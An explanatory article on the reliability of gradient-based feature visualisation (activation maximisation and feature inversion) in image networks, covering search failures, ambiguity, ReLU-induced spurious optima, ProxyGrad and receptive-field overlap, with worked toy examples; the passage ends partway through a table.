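# How reliable is gradient-based inversion for interpreting deep network features?

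## What do activation maximisation and feature inversion compute, and how can they fail?

Activation maximisation and feature inversion are techniques for studying what a neural network trained on images has learned. In both, a researcher starts with an image of random noise and alters it gradually until the network's internal response to it has some chosen property. Activation maximisation makes one part of the network respond as strongly as possible, while feature inversion makes a whole layer respond as it did to a particular photograph. Researchers then treat the finished image as evidence of what that part of the network responds to or, in feature inversion, of how much of the photograph the layer has kept.

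How much we can trust such an image depends partly on the search that produced it. A strange image may mean that the network has learned something strange, but it may also mean that the search stopped too early, that it found one of many equally good answers, or that the best answer is an odd input the network would never receive in practice.

### Units, layers and gradients

An image network takes an image as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In many image networks this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer works on the pixels, and each later layer works on the outputs of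 the one before. The last layer has one unit for each category. Training adjusts the weights until the network classifies most images correctly.

Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch, such as 3×3 positions. Units of the same kind share one set of weights, called a filter, and each applies it at a different position in the image. The outputs of one filter form a channel, and a layer usually has dozens or hundreds of channels.

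Both techniques rely on the gradient of a response with respect to the input, which is a list with one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the response would rise if that value increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the layers. Training uses gradients to change the weights, whereas these techniques keep the weights fixed and change the image.

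### Where the methods came from

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation under that name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They wanted to know what the units above the first layer did in networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. Collecting the training images that activated a unit most left open how many images to keep and what they had in common, so they used gradient ascent to construct a new image that strongly activated the unit. On these small images, most random starting points led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) then applied the method to convolutional networks.

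Feature inversion of modern networks dates from *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), which cites similar, older algorithms for inverting neural networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to know what information each layer preserves. If a layer helps to recognise a fox, its response should not depend on the lighting or camera angle, and an image rebuilt from that response should show which details were lost.

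Activation maximisation can target a single unit, a whole channel or the unit for a category. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that popularised the technique, favours it over searching a dataset because it can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears with those causes in photographs. The method is still used in much its original form. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied it to three convolutional networks and to a vision transformer, a newer design without the convolutional layers those networks use.

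### The two objectives

Write x for the image and f(x) for the response of the chosen unit. Activation maximisation looks for the x that makes

f(x) − R(x)

as large as possible. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a natural one, and is the simplest form of image prior. Some limit on the image is necessary in any case, because in many networks a unit's response keeps growing as the contrast goes up, and there would then be no maximum to find. Erhan and colleagues used no penalty but held the image's norm, its overall size as a list of numbers, at a fixed value.

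For feature inversion, let Φ(x) be the list of all the responses in a layer and Φ₀ the target, usually the response Φ(x₀) that the researcher recorded for a real photograph x₀. The search looks for the x that makes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + R(x)

as small as possible. The first term is the squared distance between the two responses, divided by the squared size of the target so that the figures are comparable across layers. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image to which the layer does not respond at all. Any image that produces the target response exactly is a preimage of it.

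Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, wrote activation maximisation and feature inversion as a single formula and solved both with the same algorithm, changing only the term that compares the response with the target.

### One step of the search

As an example, suppose an "image" has two pixels, a and b, which can have any value, and a single unit has the response f = ReLU(2a − b − 1). The penalty R = ½(a² + b²) discourages extreme values.

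Suppose the search stands at a = 1, b = 0. The total inside the ReLU is 1, so the response is 1, the penalty is 0.5 and the objective f − R is 0.5. The gradient of the response is (2, −1): brightening a raises it, brightening b lowers it. The gradient of the penalty is (1, 0). Subtracting one from the other gives (1, −1), the direction in which the objective climbs fastest. The search moves a short way in that direction. With a step size of 0.1 the new image is a = 1.1, b = −0.1, the response is 1.3, the penalty is 0.61, and the objective has gone up to 0.69. Then the whole calculation starts again from the new image. In general the rule is

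x ← x + η (∇f(x) − ∇R(x)),

where ∇ stands for the gradient and η for the step size.

Inversion uses the same rule with the sign reversed, because it aims to reduce a quantity. This example omits the penalty and the division for simplicity. The target is 3, which is the response to the original image a = 2, b = 0. At the starting point a = 1, b = 0, the response is 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4, and its gradient is (−8, 4). A step of size 0.05 against this gradient leads to a = 1.4, b = −0.2, where the response is 2 and the squared error is 1.

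Realistic searches differ mainly in scale. A worked example in Fleuret's lecture notes, *Optimizing inputs*, starts from faint noise and takes 250 steps to reach an image that excites the "paper towel" unit of VGG16, an image classifier. The image consists of about 150,000 numbers (3 × 224 × 224). Mahendran and Vedaldi took 300 steps, using momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

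### Receptive field, stride and overlap

A unit in a convolutional network depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field, which grows with depth. In a stack of three convolutional layers with 3×3 filters that move one position at a time, a unit in the first layer covers 3×3 pixels. A unit in the second layer covers a 3×3 block of first-layer units, whose patches together span 5×5 pixels, and a unit in the third layer covers 7×7 pixels.

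The distance a filter moves between neighbouring positions is its stride. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula that takes it into account. For layers 1 to L with filter widths k and strides s, the width of the receptive field is

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁.

If every width is 3 and every stride is 1, this gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. The receptive fields of neighbouring units are 1 pixel apart, because that distance is the product of all the strides.

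Two units side by side in the top layer therefore have 7×7 fields one pixel apart, which share six of their seven columns, or 42 of 49 pixels. The fields overlap because the stride is shorter than the filter. If all three layers had a stride of 3, the fields would be 27 pixels wide and 27 pixels apart, so they would lie next to each other without overlapping. Fields in trained networks usually overlap heavily. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, Mahendran and Vedaldi list a field 163 pixels wide and a stride of 16, so neighbouring fields share 147 of their 163 columns. Units at the same position in different channels have the same field.

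Theoretical receptive fields are upper limits on what a unit can depend on. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that the pixels with non-negligible influence occupy only a fraction of the theoretical field, and that influence fades from the centre outwards roughly like a bell curve. Two units may therefore share fewer influential pixels than the overlap of their theoretical fields suggests.

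When activation maximisation targets a single unit, the gradient can change only the pixels in that unit's receptive field. Inversion has to match target activations for every unit in a layer at once. In the three-layer example, a pixel away from the border lies in 49 receptive fields per channel, so changing it to bring one unit closer to its target can push others away from theirs.

### Three faults

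Search failure means that the search ends at a worse value of the objective than one it could have reached. This happens with the two-pixel unit if the maximisation starts at a = 0, b = 0. The total inside the ReLU is −1 there, so the response is 0 and stays 0 under any small change to the pixels. The gradient is therefore zero, and the search never moves. Yet a = 2, b = −1 gives a response of 4 and a penalty of 2.5, so the objective is 1.5, compared with 0 at the start. The starting point is a spurious local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it although a better input exists elsewhere. To detect search failure, one compares the final value of the objective with a value that another input is known to reach, because the picture's appearance doesn't show whether the search failed.

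Ambiguity means that different inputs satisfy the objective equally well. In the inversion example, the search that began at a = 1, b = 0 settles at a = 1.8, b = −0.4, while a search from a = 0, b = −3 settles at a = 0.4, b = −3.2. Both produce the target response of 3 exactly, and neither is the original image. The search works correctly, but the response does not contain enough information to identify the original. In a real network, that missing information can be the most interesting thing about the response. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph from the 1,000 numbers that AlexNet computes just before its final probabilities. All five are practically equivalent to the network, so the visible differences between them have little effect on those numbers.

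Detecting ambiguity requires restarting the search from different images. If the resulting images differ but their final objective values agree, the objective does not determine a single image. If the values differ too, some of the searches have failed. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran this check with 24 starts for each photograph. The check cannot distinguish searches that all succeed from searches that all fall short by the same amount, so agreement between restarts is stronger evidence when the shared value is known to be good.

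The remaining fault, an unrepresentative optimum, can occur even when the search is perfect and the answer is unique. Fleuret illustrates it with a classifier that tells men from women by height alone, where each group's heights follow a bell curve. A three-metre person would be far more likely to be a man than a two-metre person would, so a search for the most "male" height moves towards unrealistically tall people. That answer is correct for the classifier but useless as a portrait of a man. The same fault appears with images, where *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising a unit without any constraint yields noise and fine repetitive patterns that the network responds to strongly, although they do not occur in real life.

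One cannot detect this fault from the objective's value, which is already at its best, so the check has to use evidence from outside the search. One can run ordinary photographs through the network, see which ones activate the unit, and ask whether the synthetic image would have led anyone to predict them.

### Why failure is easier to spot in inversion

When the target of an inversion comes from a real photograph x₀, x₀ itself matches the target perfectly, so the lowest possible error without a penalty is zero. A search that ends at an error of 0.1 has therefore failed to reach the minimum, however complicated the network is and whether or not anyone knows what a good reconstruction should look like. The search may be stuck at a spurious local optimum or may only have needed more steps, and the remaining error is not enough to tell which.

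A penalty weakens the test, because the best solution may then be a smoother image with a somewhat worse match. The original photograph matches perfectly, so its total objective is just its penalty, R(x₀), and a search that ends above that value has certainly failed. If a search ends below it with some error left over, the error could come from either the penalty or a failed search.

The test also needs a target that some image can produce. Mahendran and Vedaldi discuss a case where this condition fails. HOG is an older, hand-designed description of an image by the directions of its edges, and object detectors built on it use a template of weights in the same format. Earlier researchers tried to picture these templates by inverting them as if they described images. But a template contains negative numbers, which no HOG description does, and even with those set to zero, usually no image matches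 it. The error left after inverting a template may therefore be the smallest possible.

Activation maximisation has no counterpart to x₀. For a unit in the first layer, the response before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the image of a given norm that maximises it is the filter itself, scaled to that norm. Deeper units generally have no such formula, so if a search ends at a response of 300, there is no known maximum to compare it with.

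Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, show that gradient ascent can fall short of the maximum without this being apparent. On artificial problems built so that the best input is a plain white image, ordinary gradient ascent often ended at a different image. They then tested ResNet18, a trained classifier whose best inputs are unknown. After 500 steps without an image prior, ordinary gradient ascent raised the class units to an average activation of about 300. The same number of steps with a modified gradient, scored on the same unmodified network, reached about 330. The ordinary search had therefore fallen short by about a tenth, which became clear only by comparison with the better search. It is still unclear whether 330 is close to the maximum.

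Real photographs provide a partial check on the search. The highest activation a unit reaches across a large collection of photographs is a lower bound on its maximum. If an unpenalised search over the same range of images ends below that value, it has failed to find the maximum. Ending above it is only weak evidence of success, because a synthetic image can activate the unit more than every photograph in the collection and still fall far short of the maximum.

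## Why does the search stall?

On ResNet18, ordinary gradient ascent reached an activation about a tenth lower than another search did. A search can fall short like this for four reasons: ReLUs that pass on no gradient, gradients so small that the image hardly changes, spurious local optima, and saddles, which are points where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. More steps can make up for small gradients and nearly always get the search past a saddle, but they do not help when the gradient is zero or the image has reached a spurious local optimum.

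In 2009, Erhan and colleagues got much the same image from most starting points. Linse and colleagues suspected that search failures had become more common since then because networks are now deeper, take larger images and use ReLUs instead of smoother functions. These possible causes are easiest to tell apart on the artificial functions they call white image problems, where the best input is an all-white image. The images are greyscale, with pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white).

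### Zero gradients

In the simplest white image problem, the score is the sum of ReLU(x) over all the pixels. A pixel that starts at 0.5 has a gradient of 1 and climbs to white, but one that starts at −0.5 stays there because its ReLU is off and its gradient is 0. Random noise puts about half the pixels below zero, so the search ends at about half the maximum score, with those dark pixels still in the image. This image is a spurious local optimum because no small change improves the score. The optimum is flat, since the dark pixels can change without affecting the score while they stay below zero.

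In a deep network, a single ReLU that is off does less damage. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, write the gradient as a product of matrices. With three hidden layers it is

∇f(x) = w D₃W₃ D₂W₂ D₁W₁,

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ hold the weights of the layers, w holds the weights of the chosen unit, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. Multiplying this out gives a sum over all the routes from a pixel to the chosen unit, and a route counts only if every ReLU along it is on. The whole gradient therefore vanishes only when every route is blocked or the remaining ones happen to cancel. Blocked routes are most likely in a narrow network, or when the chosen unit has a ReLU of its own and that ReLU is off. A researcher can avoid the second case by maximising the unit's total before the ReLU.

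Fischetti and Jo (2017) gave an early report of dead starts in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*. Their network recognised handwritten digits with only three hidden layers of eight ReLUs each, yet a preliminary version of gradient ascent often failed to find any image that gave the chosen unit an activation above zero. They then solved the same problem exactly, in less than a second per unit, by giving each ReLU a yes-or-no variable and having a solver rule out combinations until it found a provably best image. This exact method does not scale to networks like ResNet18, since even a digit network with fewer than 200 hidden units could take an hour or more.

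Larger networks also contain units that are hard to activate. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (Kobayashi and Shouno, 2020) reports 13 channels near the input of a ResNet34 that stayed at zero for every image in the ImageNet validation set. A search for an input that activates one of these channels would have no gradient to follow if it started from any of those images. The channels still matter to the network, because adding random noise to all 13 raised its classification loss by about 1.27.

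visual, a software library for making such images, includes a fix for dead starts that comes from an older library called Lucid. When the gradient leaving a layer of ReLUs is zero everywhere for an image, the code substitutes a gradient that passes through the ReLUs that are off, provided it would push their totals up. It does this for the first 16 steps only and then returns to the ordinary gradient. This gets the search moving, but it can't help one that gets stuck later.

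### Slow progress

A leaky ReLU, LReLU(z), has no plateau because it leaves positive totals z unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small number s, called the negative slope. The sum of LReLU(x) over all pixels has one maximum, the white image, and the gradient at every pixel points towards it.

But the pixels move at very different speeds. With s = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.5 turns white in 50 steps. A pixel that starts at −0.5 needs 500 steps to reach zero and another 100 to turn white. Linse and colleagues call this the race of patterns. Someone who stopped after 50 steps would see white specks on a dark background. The starting noise alone determines where these specks appear, but the viewer might conclude that the function responds to specks in those places.

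The delay grows with depth because the slopes multiply. A path through three leaky ReLUs carries only a thousandth as much gradient when all three are off as when all three are on. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length doesn't remove the difference, since it speeds up fast and slow pixels by the same factor.

Rescaling does help when the gradient is small for every pixel, which can happen in ordinary ReLU networks too. In a case study, Tong and colleagues used a network with 1,000 inputs, six hidden layers of 1,000 units and random weights. They multiplied the raw gradient by step sizes from 5 to 50,000 and ran 1,000 steps with each. The search converged poorly at 5 and 50, where the steps were too short, and also did worse at 50,000, where they were too long. A researcher who chose 5 would have seen the objective level off at a poor value even though the search was not stuck in a local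 optimum.

### Spurious local optima

Another white image problem shows how a search can get stuck although every pixel has a gradient. For one pixel, the function is

f(x) = LReLU(x) + LReLU(−px), with p = 0.2 and s = 0.1.

At white, x = 1, the first term is 1 and the second is −0.02, so the score is 0.98. At black, x = −1, the terms are −0.1 and 0.2, so the score is 0.10. At x = 0, the score is 0. The slope is 1 − ps = 0.98 on the positive side and s − p = −0.1 on the negative side, so the score rises in both directions away from zero. A pixel that starts at 0.01 therefore goes to white, and one that starts at −0.01 goes to black. Both ends are local maxima within the permitted range, but the maximum at black is spurious.

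Taking more steps or larger ones doesn't help here, because the gradient of a negative pixel points away from white. A random change can move the pixel above zero, but the score has to fall first. On the plateau of the plain ReLU, a random change doesn't lower the score.

With n pixels, the function is the sum of n copies of this formula. Each pixel can settle at white or black independently of the others, so there are 2ⁿ local maxima, and only one of them is the all-white image. If half the pixels start negative, the average score per pixel ends at (0.98 + 0.10)/2 = 0.54, about 55% of the best possible.

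Restarting from new random images does almost nothing to prevent the stall. With ten pixels, a random start has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having every pixel positive, and with as many pixels as a photograph, the chance is effectively zero. The final scores would not reveal the failure either. In a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels, the share of negative pixels hardly varies between random starts, so almost every search would end with a score within one percentage point of 55%.

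Linse and colleagues also give an example in which neighbouring units share pixels, a convolution with a 3×3 filter and a stride of 1. At each position, the unit's total is the pixel to the left, minus p times the pixel to the right, plus p times the pixel to the lower right:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −p |
| 0 | 0 | p |

The function adds up the leaky ReLU of these totals. A white image gives 1 − p + p = 1 at every position, which is the best possible average, ignoring the borders. Gradient ascent ended far from white, and different starting images led to very different patterns.

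One such pattern, a checkerboard whose cells are two pixels wide and one pixel high, is easy to check by hand with the same p and s as before. Every total is either 1.4 or −1.4, and the average score is (1.4 − 0.14)/2 = 0.63, well below 1. If a single black pixel is brightened, the unit to its right is off and gains only 0.1, the unit to its left is on and loses 0.2, and the unit to its upper left is off and gains 0.02. The overall slope is −0.08, so the search keeps the pixel black. The white pixels stay white for similar reasons, so the checkerboard is a local maximum.

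Researchers who use activation maximisation know that the search can get stuck in a local optimum. Zhu and Cangelosi describe gradient ascent as an attempt to find a local maximum of a non-convex problem, which can have several peaks of different heights. Kobayashi and Shouno warn that the outcome "may be a boring local solution". The white image functions prove that ReLUs and leaky ReLUs can produce spurious optima in very simple functions. But these functions were designed to have such optima, or at least to make them easy to find, so they don't show how often a search encounters them in a network trained on photographs.

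### Saddles and region boundaries

The function h = |b| − |a| has a saddle at a = b = 0. Moving a away from 0 lowers h, and moving b away from 0 raises it. A network can compute h with four ReLUs, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Software usually sets the gradient of a ReLU to 0 at exactly 0, so a search that starts at the saddle never moves. But at a = 0 and b = 0.001, the gradient in b is 1, and a search that starts there with a step size of 0.05 brings b to about 1 in 20 steps.

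The search stalls for longer on smooth functions. For b² − a², the gradient in b is 2b, which is tiny near the saddle, so the same journey takes 73 steps. The search escapes in both cases, and starting from random noise makes it very unlikely to land exactly on a saddle.

ReLU networks behave like the first function because they are piecewise linear. Inputs that switch on the same ReLUs form a linear region, where the response is linear and its gradient is constant. Apart from plateaus and the edges of the permitted range, peaks and saddles lie on the boundaries between regions, where the gradient jumps from one value to another. For instance, the function −|a| has a gradient of 1 or −1 right up to its peak. The size of the gradient is therefore an unreliable sign of whether the search has reached a peak or saddle, as Tong and colleagues point out. For the same reason, adding a random nudge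 whenever the gradient becomes small, a common remedy for smooth functions, does not carry over to ReLU networks.

Boundaries can also slow a search down without trapping it. The function b − 10|a| has a ridge along a = 0, and the best path follows the ridge in the direction of increasing b. But the gradient is (−10, 1) where a > 0 and (10, 1) where a < 0, so the search jumps back and forth across the ridge, and only about a tenth of each step's length is along it. The search can appear to have stalled even though more steps would still bring progress.

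Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, argue that the problem is worse in large networks, which have so many regions that each is typically very small. The gradient at the current image is valid only inside the region containing that image, and a step of ordinary length may end in a region where the gradient is quite different. Short steps leave the search stuck near a local maximum, and longer steps don't reliably help it escape. Their method accounts for how the response would change if particular ReLUs switched on or off. They tested it on networks with random weights. On the smallest, with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, it reached an average response of 43.95, while the simpler gradient methods ended between 40.6 and 41.7.

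Tong and colleagues provide the better evidence that plain gradient ascent gets stuck and isn't just slow. Their method keeps track of the best input so far and, after a set number of steps with little improvement, continues from a randomly shifted copy of it. They compared this with plain ascent on 36 sizes of network, with 20 random networks of each size and two hours for every run. The perturbed search did better overall, though its lead was smallest in the widest networks, where steps take longest and each run completes fewer of them. They infer that plain ascent falls behind late in the run, after it gets stuck at a local optimum. This is reasonable, because we wouldn't expect random shifts to make the climb much faster. However, the networks had random weights, and training could make such optima either rarer or more common.

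### What ProxyGrad shows about a trained network

Raising the negative slope s removes some spurious optima. In the one-pixel example, black is a local maximum only when s is smaller than p. At s = 1 every leaky ReLU is linear, so the whole network is linear and has no spurious optima. But changing the slope of a trained network also changes its responses, so the resulting image would reflect a different network.

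Linse and colleagues' method, ProxyGrad, changes the ReLU slope only in the backward pass. The forward pass uses the original network and records which ReLUs are on. The backward pass uses a copy with the same weights, in which a ReLU that is off multiplies the gradient by s instead of blocking it. The search follows this substitute gradient, but the original network still computes the score.

The one-pixel example shows how this can free a search. At x = −0.5 the true gradient is −0.1, which leads to black. With a slope of 0.3 in the backward pass, the substitute gradient is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which leads to white. The search escapes by following a direction that first lowers the true score from 0.05 to 0, then raises it to 0.98. Because the substitute gradient can lower the true score, it doesn't guarantee a better result in general.

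In the test on ResNet18, which had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, each search started from noise on a grey background. Linse and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length before taking a step, so larger gradients could not explain a difference. Some runs had no image prior, while others blurred the image and rotated it slightly after every step. The average activations were roughly as follows:

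| Steps | Image prior | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | blur and rotation | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | none | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | blur and rotation | 100 | 130 |

Searches that used leaky ReLUs in both the forward and backward passes tended to produce images that activated the original network less than those from ordinary searches, at every slope tested. ProxyGrad helped only up to a point. Activations fell again when the slope became very steep, and at a slope of 0.3 a search for the class "poncho" produced something like animal faces.

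Ordinary ascent without an image prior fell short at 500 steps, but this does not prove that it was stuck at a spurious optimum. It went from 40 to 300 between steps 10 and 500, and may still have been climbing when the run ended. All steps had the same length, so a search gets further in 500 steps if its direction changes less from step to step. Linse and colleagues conclude that ProxyGrad's direction is more stable, which alone could account for the gap. They attribute the improvement to fewer local maxima and more equal speeds, but ProxyGrad changes both at once, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

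A longer run would help to show whether ordinary ascent was slow or stuck. It was slow if it eventually reached 330, and stuck if it levelled off at 310 regardless of the number or size of the steps. Linse and colleagues ran searches of 2,500 steps, but they used those to compare the pictures by eye.

The runs with blur and rotation are even harder to interpret. Blurring undoes part of every step, so the final activation depends on how much each step adds relative to how much the blur removes. A direction that loses less activation to blurring would finish higher even if there were no local optima.

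The search may also stall because the gradient at a single point soon stops being a good guide. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) also leaves the forward pass alone, but replaces the on/off switch of each ReLU in the backward pass with a gradual one. A ReLU just below its threshold then still passes on some of the gradient, because slightly different images would switch many of these ReLUs on. Under some simplifying assumptions, the softened gradient approximates an average over nearby images, which should remain a good guide for longer than the gradient at a single point. In tests on three networks, taking a few steps from a photograph along the softened gradient gave better average scores than ordinary gradient ascent on all five of the paper's main measures of explanation quality. Those measures assess how well the change to the photograph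 accounts for the network's output, not whether either search was near a maximum.

It is also uncertain whether the higher activations make the images more informative. Linse and colleagues find ProxyGrad's class images cleaner and their shapes more distinct, but this is their own visual judgement. The animal faces in the poncho image suggest that the substitute gradient can itself add content. A better maximum also need not be easier to interpret. Fischetti and Jo found provably optimal images for their digit network but could not recognise a visual pattern in the examples they show.

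### Why training suffers less

Gradient descent routinely trains networks full of ReLUs, but it has trouble optimizing a single input image. Yu and Gao note that the loss landscape can be more complex for an input search than for training, even though the search usually has far fewer numbers to adjust.

Part of the difference, as Linse and colleagues explain, is that thousands or millions of examples shape the training objective, while activation maximisation has one input and one fixed set of weights. Suppose a ReLU is off for 90% of photographs. An input search that starts from a random photograph has a 90% chance of getting no gradient through that ReLU. A training step usually averages over a batch of images, and in a batch of 64 the chance that the ReLU is off for all of them is about 1 in 850. Its weights therefore keep receiving gradients unless it is off for every training example.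 Training also draws a new batch at each step, which changes the objective slightly and can move the weights out of a shallow local minimum. An input search has the same objective at every step unless the researcher adds random changes.

Training and activation maximisation also differ in what counts as success. Fischetti and Jo observe that insisting on provably optimal weights is a poor policy for training, because such weights overfit the training examples. Any weights that work well on new images are good enough, even if others would achieve a better value of the training objective. Activation maximisation, however, is meant to find the maximum, so a search that stops short of it has failed.

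Linse and colleagues also used ProxyGrad to train two types of network on three sets of photographs. In one of the six combinations, test accuracy rose from 56.0% with ordinary ReLUs to 62.9% with ProxyGrad. In the other five, even the best slope raised it by at most 1.3 percentage points.

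## What does overlap between receptive fields do to the search?

If the receptive fields in a layer do not overlap, feature inversion splits into many small problems. Suppose the layer has P positions and every pixel lies under exactly one of them. Write x₁ for the patch of pixels under position 1, φ(x₁) for the responses of all the channels there and t₁ for their targets, and so on for the other positions. Without a penalty, and without the division by the size of the target, the error is

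E = ‖φ(x₁) − t₁‖² + ‖φ(x₂) − t₂‖² + … + ‖φ(x_P) − t_P‖².

Each patch appears in only one term, so changing it cannot move the units at other positions away from their targets. One can therefore find the best image by solving each patch separately and putting the solutions side by side.

Search failures are easy to repair when patches can be solved independently. Suppose a random start has a 90% chance of solving any given patch, and the image has 1,000 patches. The chance that one random start solves them all is effectively zero. But if the targets come from a real photograph, any patch with remaining error has failed, so one can keep the solved patches and restart only the others. After six rounds, the expected number of unsolved patches is 1,000 × 0.1⁶, or 0.001.

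Overlap in even one layer between the pixels and the target layer couples neighbouring patches, so replacing a failed patch disturbs the patches around it. An image prior that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels has the same effect, even if the receptive fields do not overlap.

### Inverting a layer patch by patch

*Gradient-adjusted Incremental Target Propagation Provides Effective Credit Assignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dalm, Ahmad et al., 2021) inverts convolutional layers one patch at a time with algebra instead of a gradient search. It needs an exact inverse of each layer because it trains networks by passing target responses backwards through the layers. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which are invertible, and each layer has as many channels as a patch has values, such as 27 for a 3×3 filter on a colour image. The weights at one position then form a square matrix, and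 multiplying the responses by its inverse recovers the patch.

The calculation recovers the whole input if the receptive fields do not overlap. If they do, it rebuilds a shared pixel once for every field that contains it and adds up the copies. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, a pixel away from the border comes out at nine times its true value. Dividing by nine would correct this, but Dalm and colleagues prefer to subtract the eight surplus copies because dividing would also weaken the error signal they need for training. Their correction uses the original input, so it would not help someone trying to discover an unknown image.

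Dividing by nine works because all nine copies of a pixel are equal when the target comes from a real image. If a researcher edits the target, for instance by raising one unit's response, the copies can differ, and then no image produces the target exactly. Without overlap, every target in this kind of layer would still have a preimage, so overlap reduces the set of targets that images can produce. As with HOG templates, an error that remains after inverting an edited target does not necessarily mean that the search failed.

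### Counting equations

Overlap also adds information about each pixel. For example, if a layer applies two filters of width 4 to a row of 12 pixels with a stride of 4, each filter fits in 3 positions, so the layer has 6 responses. A stride of 2 gives 5 positions and 10 responses, and a stride of 1 gives 9 positions and 18 responses.

If the responses are plain weighted sums, each is a linear equation in the 12 inputs. Six equations cannot determine 12 unknowns, so at a stride of 4 infinitely many inputs match the target. At a stride of 1 there are more equations than unknowns, and for most pairs of filters only one input matches.

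Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique answer. If each filter's weights sum to zero, as they do in many edge detectors, raising all 12 inputs by the same amount leaves all 18 responses unchanged. ReLUs also reduce the number of equations, because the output of a ReLU equals its total only when the unit is on. When it is off, we know only that the total is not above zero. If half of the 18 units are off, nine equations and nine inequalities remain.

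Qian, Nassar and Hansen (2020), in *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning*, derive the same kind of count for images. They were studying whether an attacker could rebuild private images from the updates that a network sends during training, and one step of their attack inverts a convolutional layer with a gradient search. For an input with C channels and width d, and an output of width d′, the layer needs at least

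h = (d/d′)² C

filters. They tested this with 5×5 filters and a stride of 2, which halves the width. A colour image has three channels, so the layer needs 2² × 3 = 12 filters. The average difference between the original and the rebuilt image was as follows:

| Filters | Mean error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.00019 |

Adding the twelfth filter reduced the error by a factor of about 200. By the same formula, a stride of 1 would reduce the filters needed from 12 to 3. The responses in this step are weighted sums without a ReLU, so the squared error has no spurious local optima. Ambiguity therefore probably caused the error at 11 filters, although slow convergence could have added to it. The search succeeded even though 5×5 fields two pixels apart overlap heavily, so overlap does not cause search failure by itself.

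Schultz, Paiton and colleagues (2018), in *Replicating Kernels with a Short Stride Allows Sparse Reconstructions*, varied the stride in sparse coding, which approximates an image as a sum of a few copies of learned patterns. With 32 patterns of about 16×16 pixels, strides of 1, 2 and 4 gave good reconstructions. A stride of 8 lost some fine detail, and a stride of 16, at which the patterns no longer overlap, gave extremely poor results.

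They then changed the number of patterns along with the stride to keep two coefficients per pixel, which took 2 patterns at a stride of 1 and 512 at a stride of 16. All the reconstructions now looked about equally good. Changing the patch size from 8×8 to 64×64 at a fixed stride also had almost no effect. The advantage of a short stride therefore came from the number of coefficients, and overlap was just a way to get them with fewer patterns. In sparse coding, however, the image is known and the search is for its coefficients, so these results support the argument based on counting equations but do not show how overlap affects a search for an unknown image.

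### A two-pixel example

A made-up layer with three units shows how overlap can cause search failure when the responses are not linear. The image has two pixels, x and y. One unit reports x² and another reports y², so their receptive fields do not overlap. The third covers both pixels and reports xy. Few real units square their input, but many give the same response to quite different patches, as x² does for 1 and −1. All three targets are 1, and the error is

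E = (x² − 1)² + (y² − 1)² + c(xy − 1)²,

where c sets how much the shared unit counts.

At c = 0 the pixels are independent. Each pixel can be 1 or −1, so there are four exact answers, and there are no spurious minima. Almost every search succeeds, but the starting image determines which answer it finds.

With any c above 0, only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are exact, because the pixels must have the same sign for xy to be 1. To see what happens to the other two answers, set y = −x and write u for x². The error becomes

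2(u − 1)² + c(u + 1)²,

which is lowest at u = (2 − c)/(2 + c), where it equals 8c/(2 + c). At c = 0.5, this gives x ≈ 0.77, y ≈ −0.77 and an error of 1.6.

This point is a spurious minimum only if the error also rises when the search moves away from the line y = −x. Adding a small amount δ to both pixels changes the error by about

δ² (16 − 24c)/(2 + c).

The change is positive when c is below 2/3 and negative when c is above it. Below 2/3, the search therefore gets stuck with one pixel of the wrong sign. Correcting the sign would require moving that pixel through 0, where the pixel's own unit is far from its target. The shared unit's error falls along the way, but at first by too little to offset the rise in the other unit's error.

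When c is between 2/3 and 2, the same point is a saddle. From c = 2 onwards, the stationary point at (0, 0) takes its place. In either case, almost every search leaves the stationary point. At c = 1, for example, small steps from any start with x + y > 0 lead to (1, 1), and from any start with x + y < 0 they lead to (−1, −1).

A stuck search would have to climb to an error of (2 + c)/(2 − c) before it could descend to an exact answer. The table also gives this error.

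| c | Exact answers | Error where the search gets stuck | Error it must climb to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | no spurious minimum | – |
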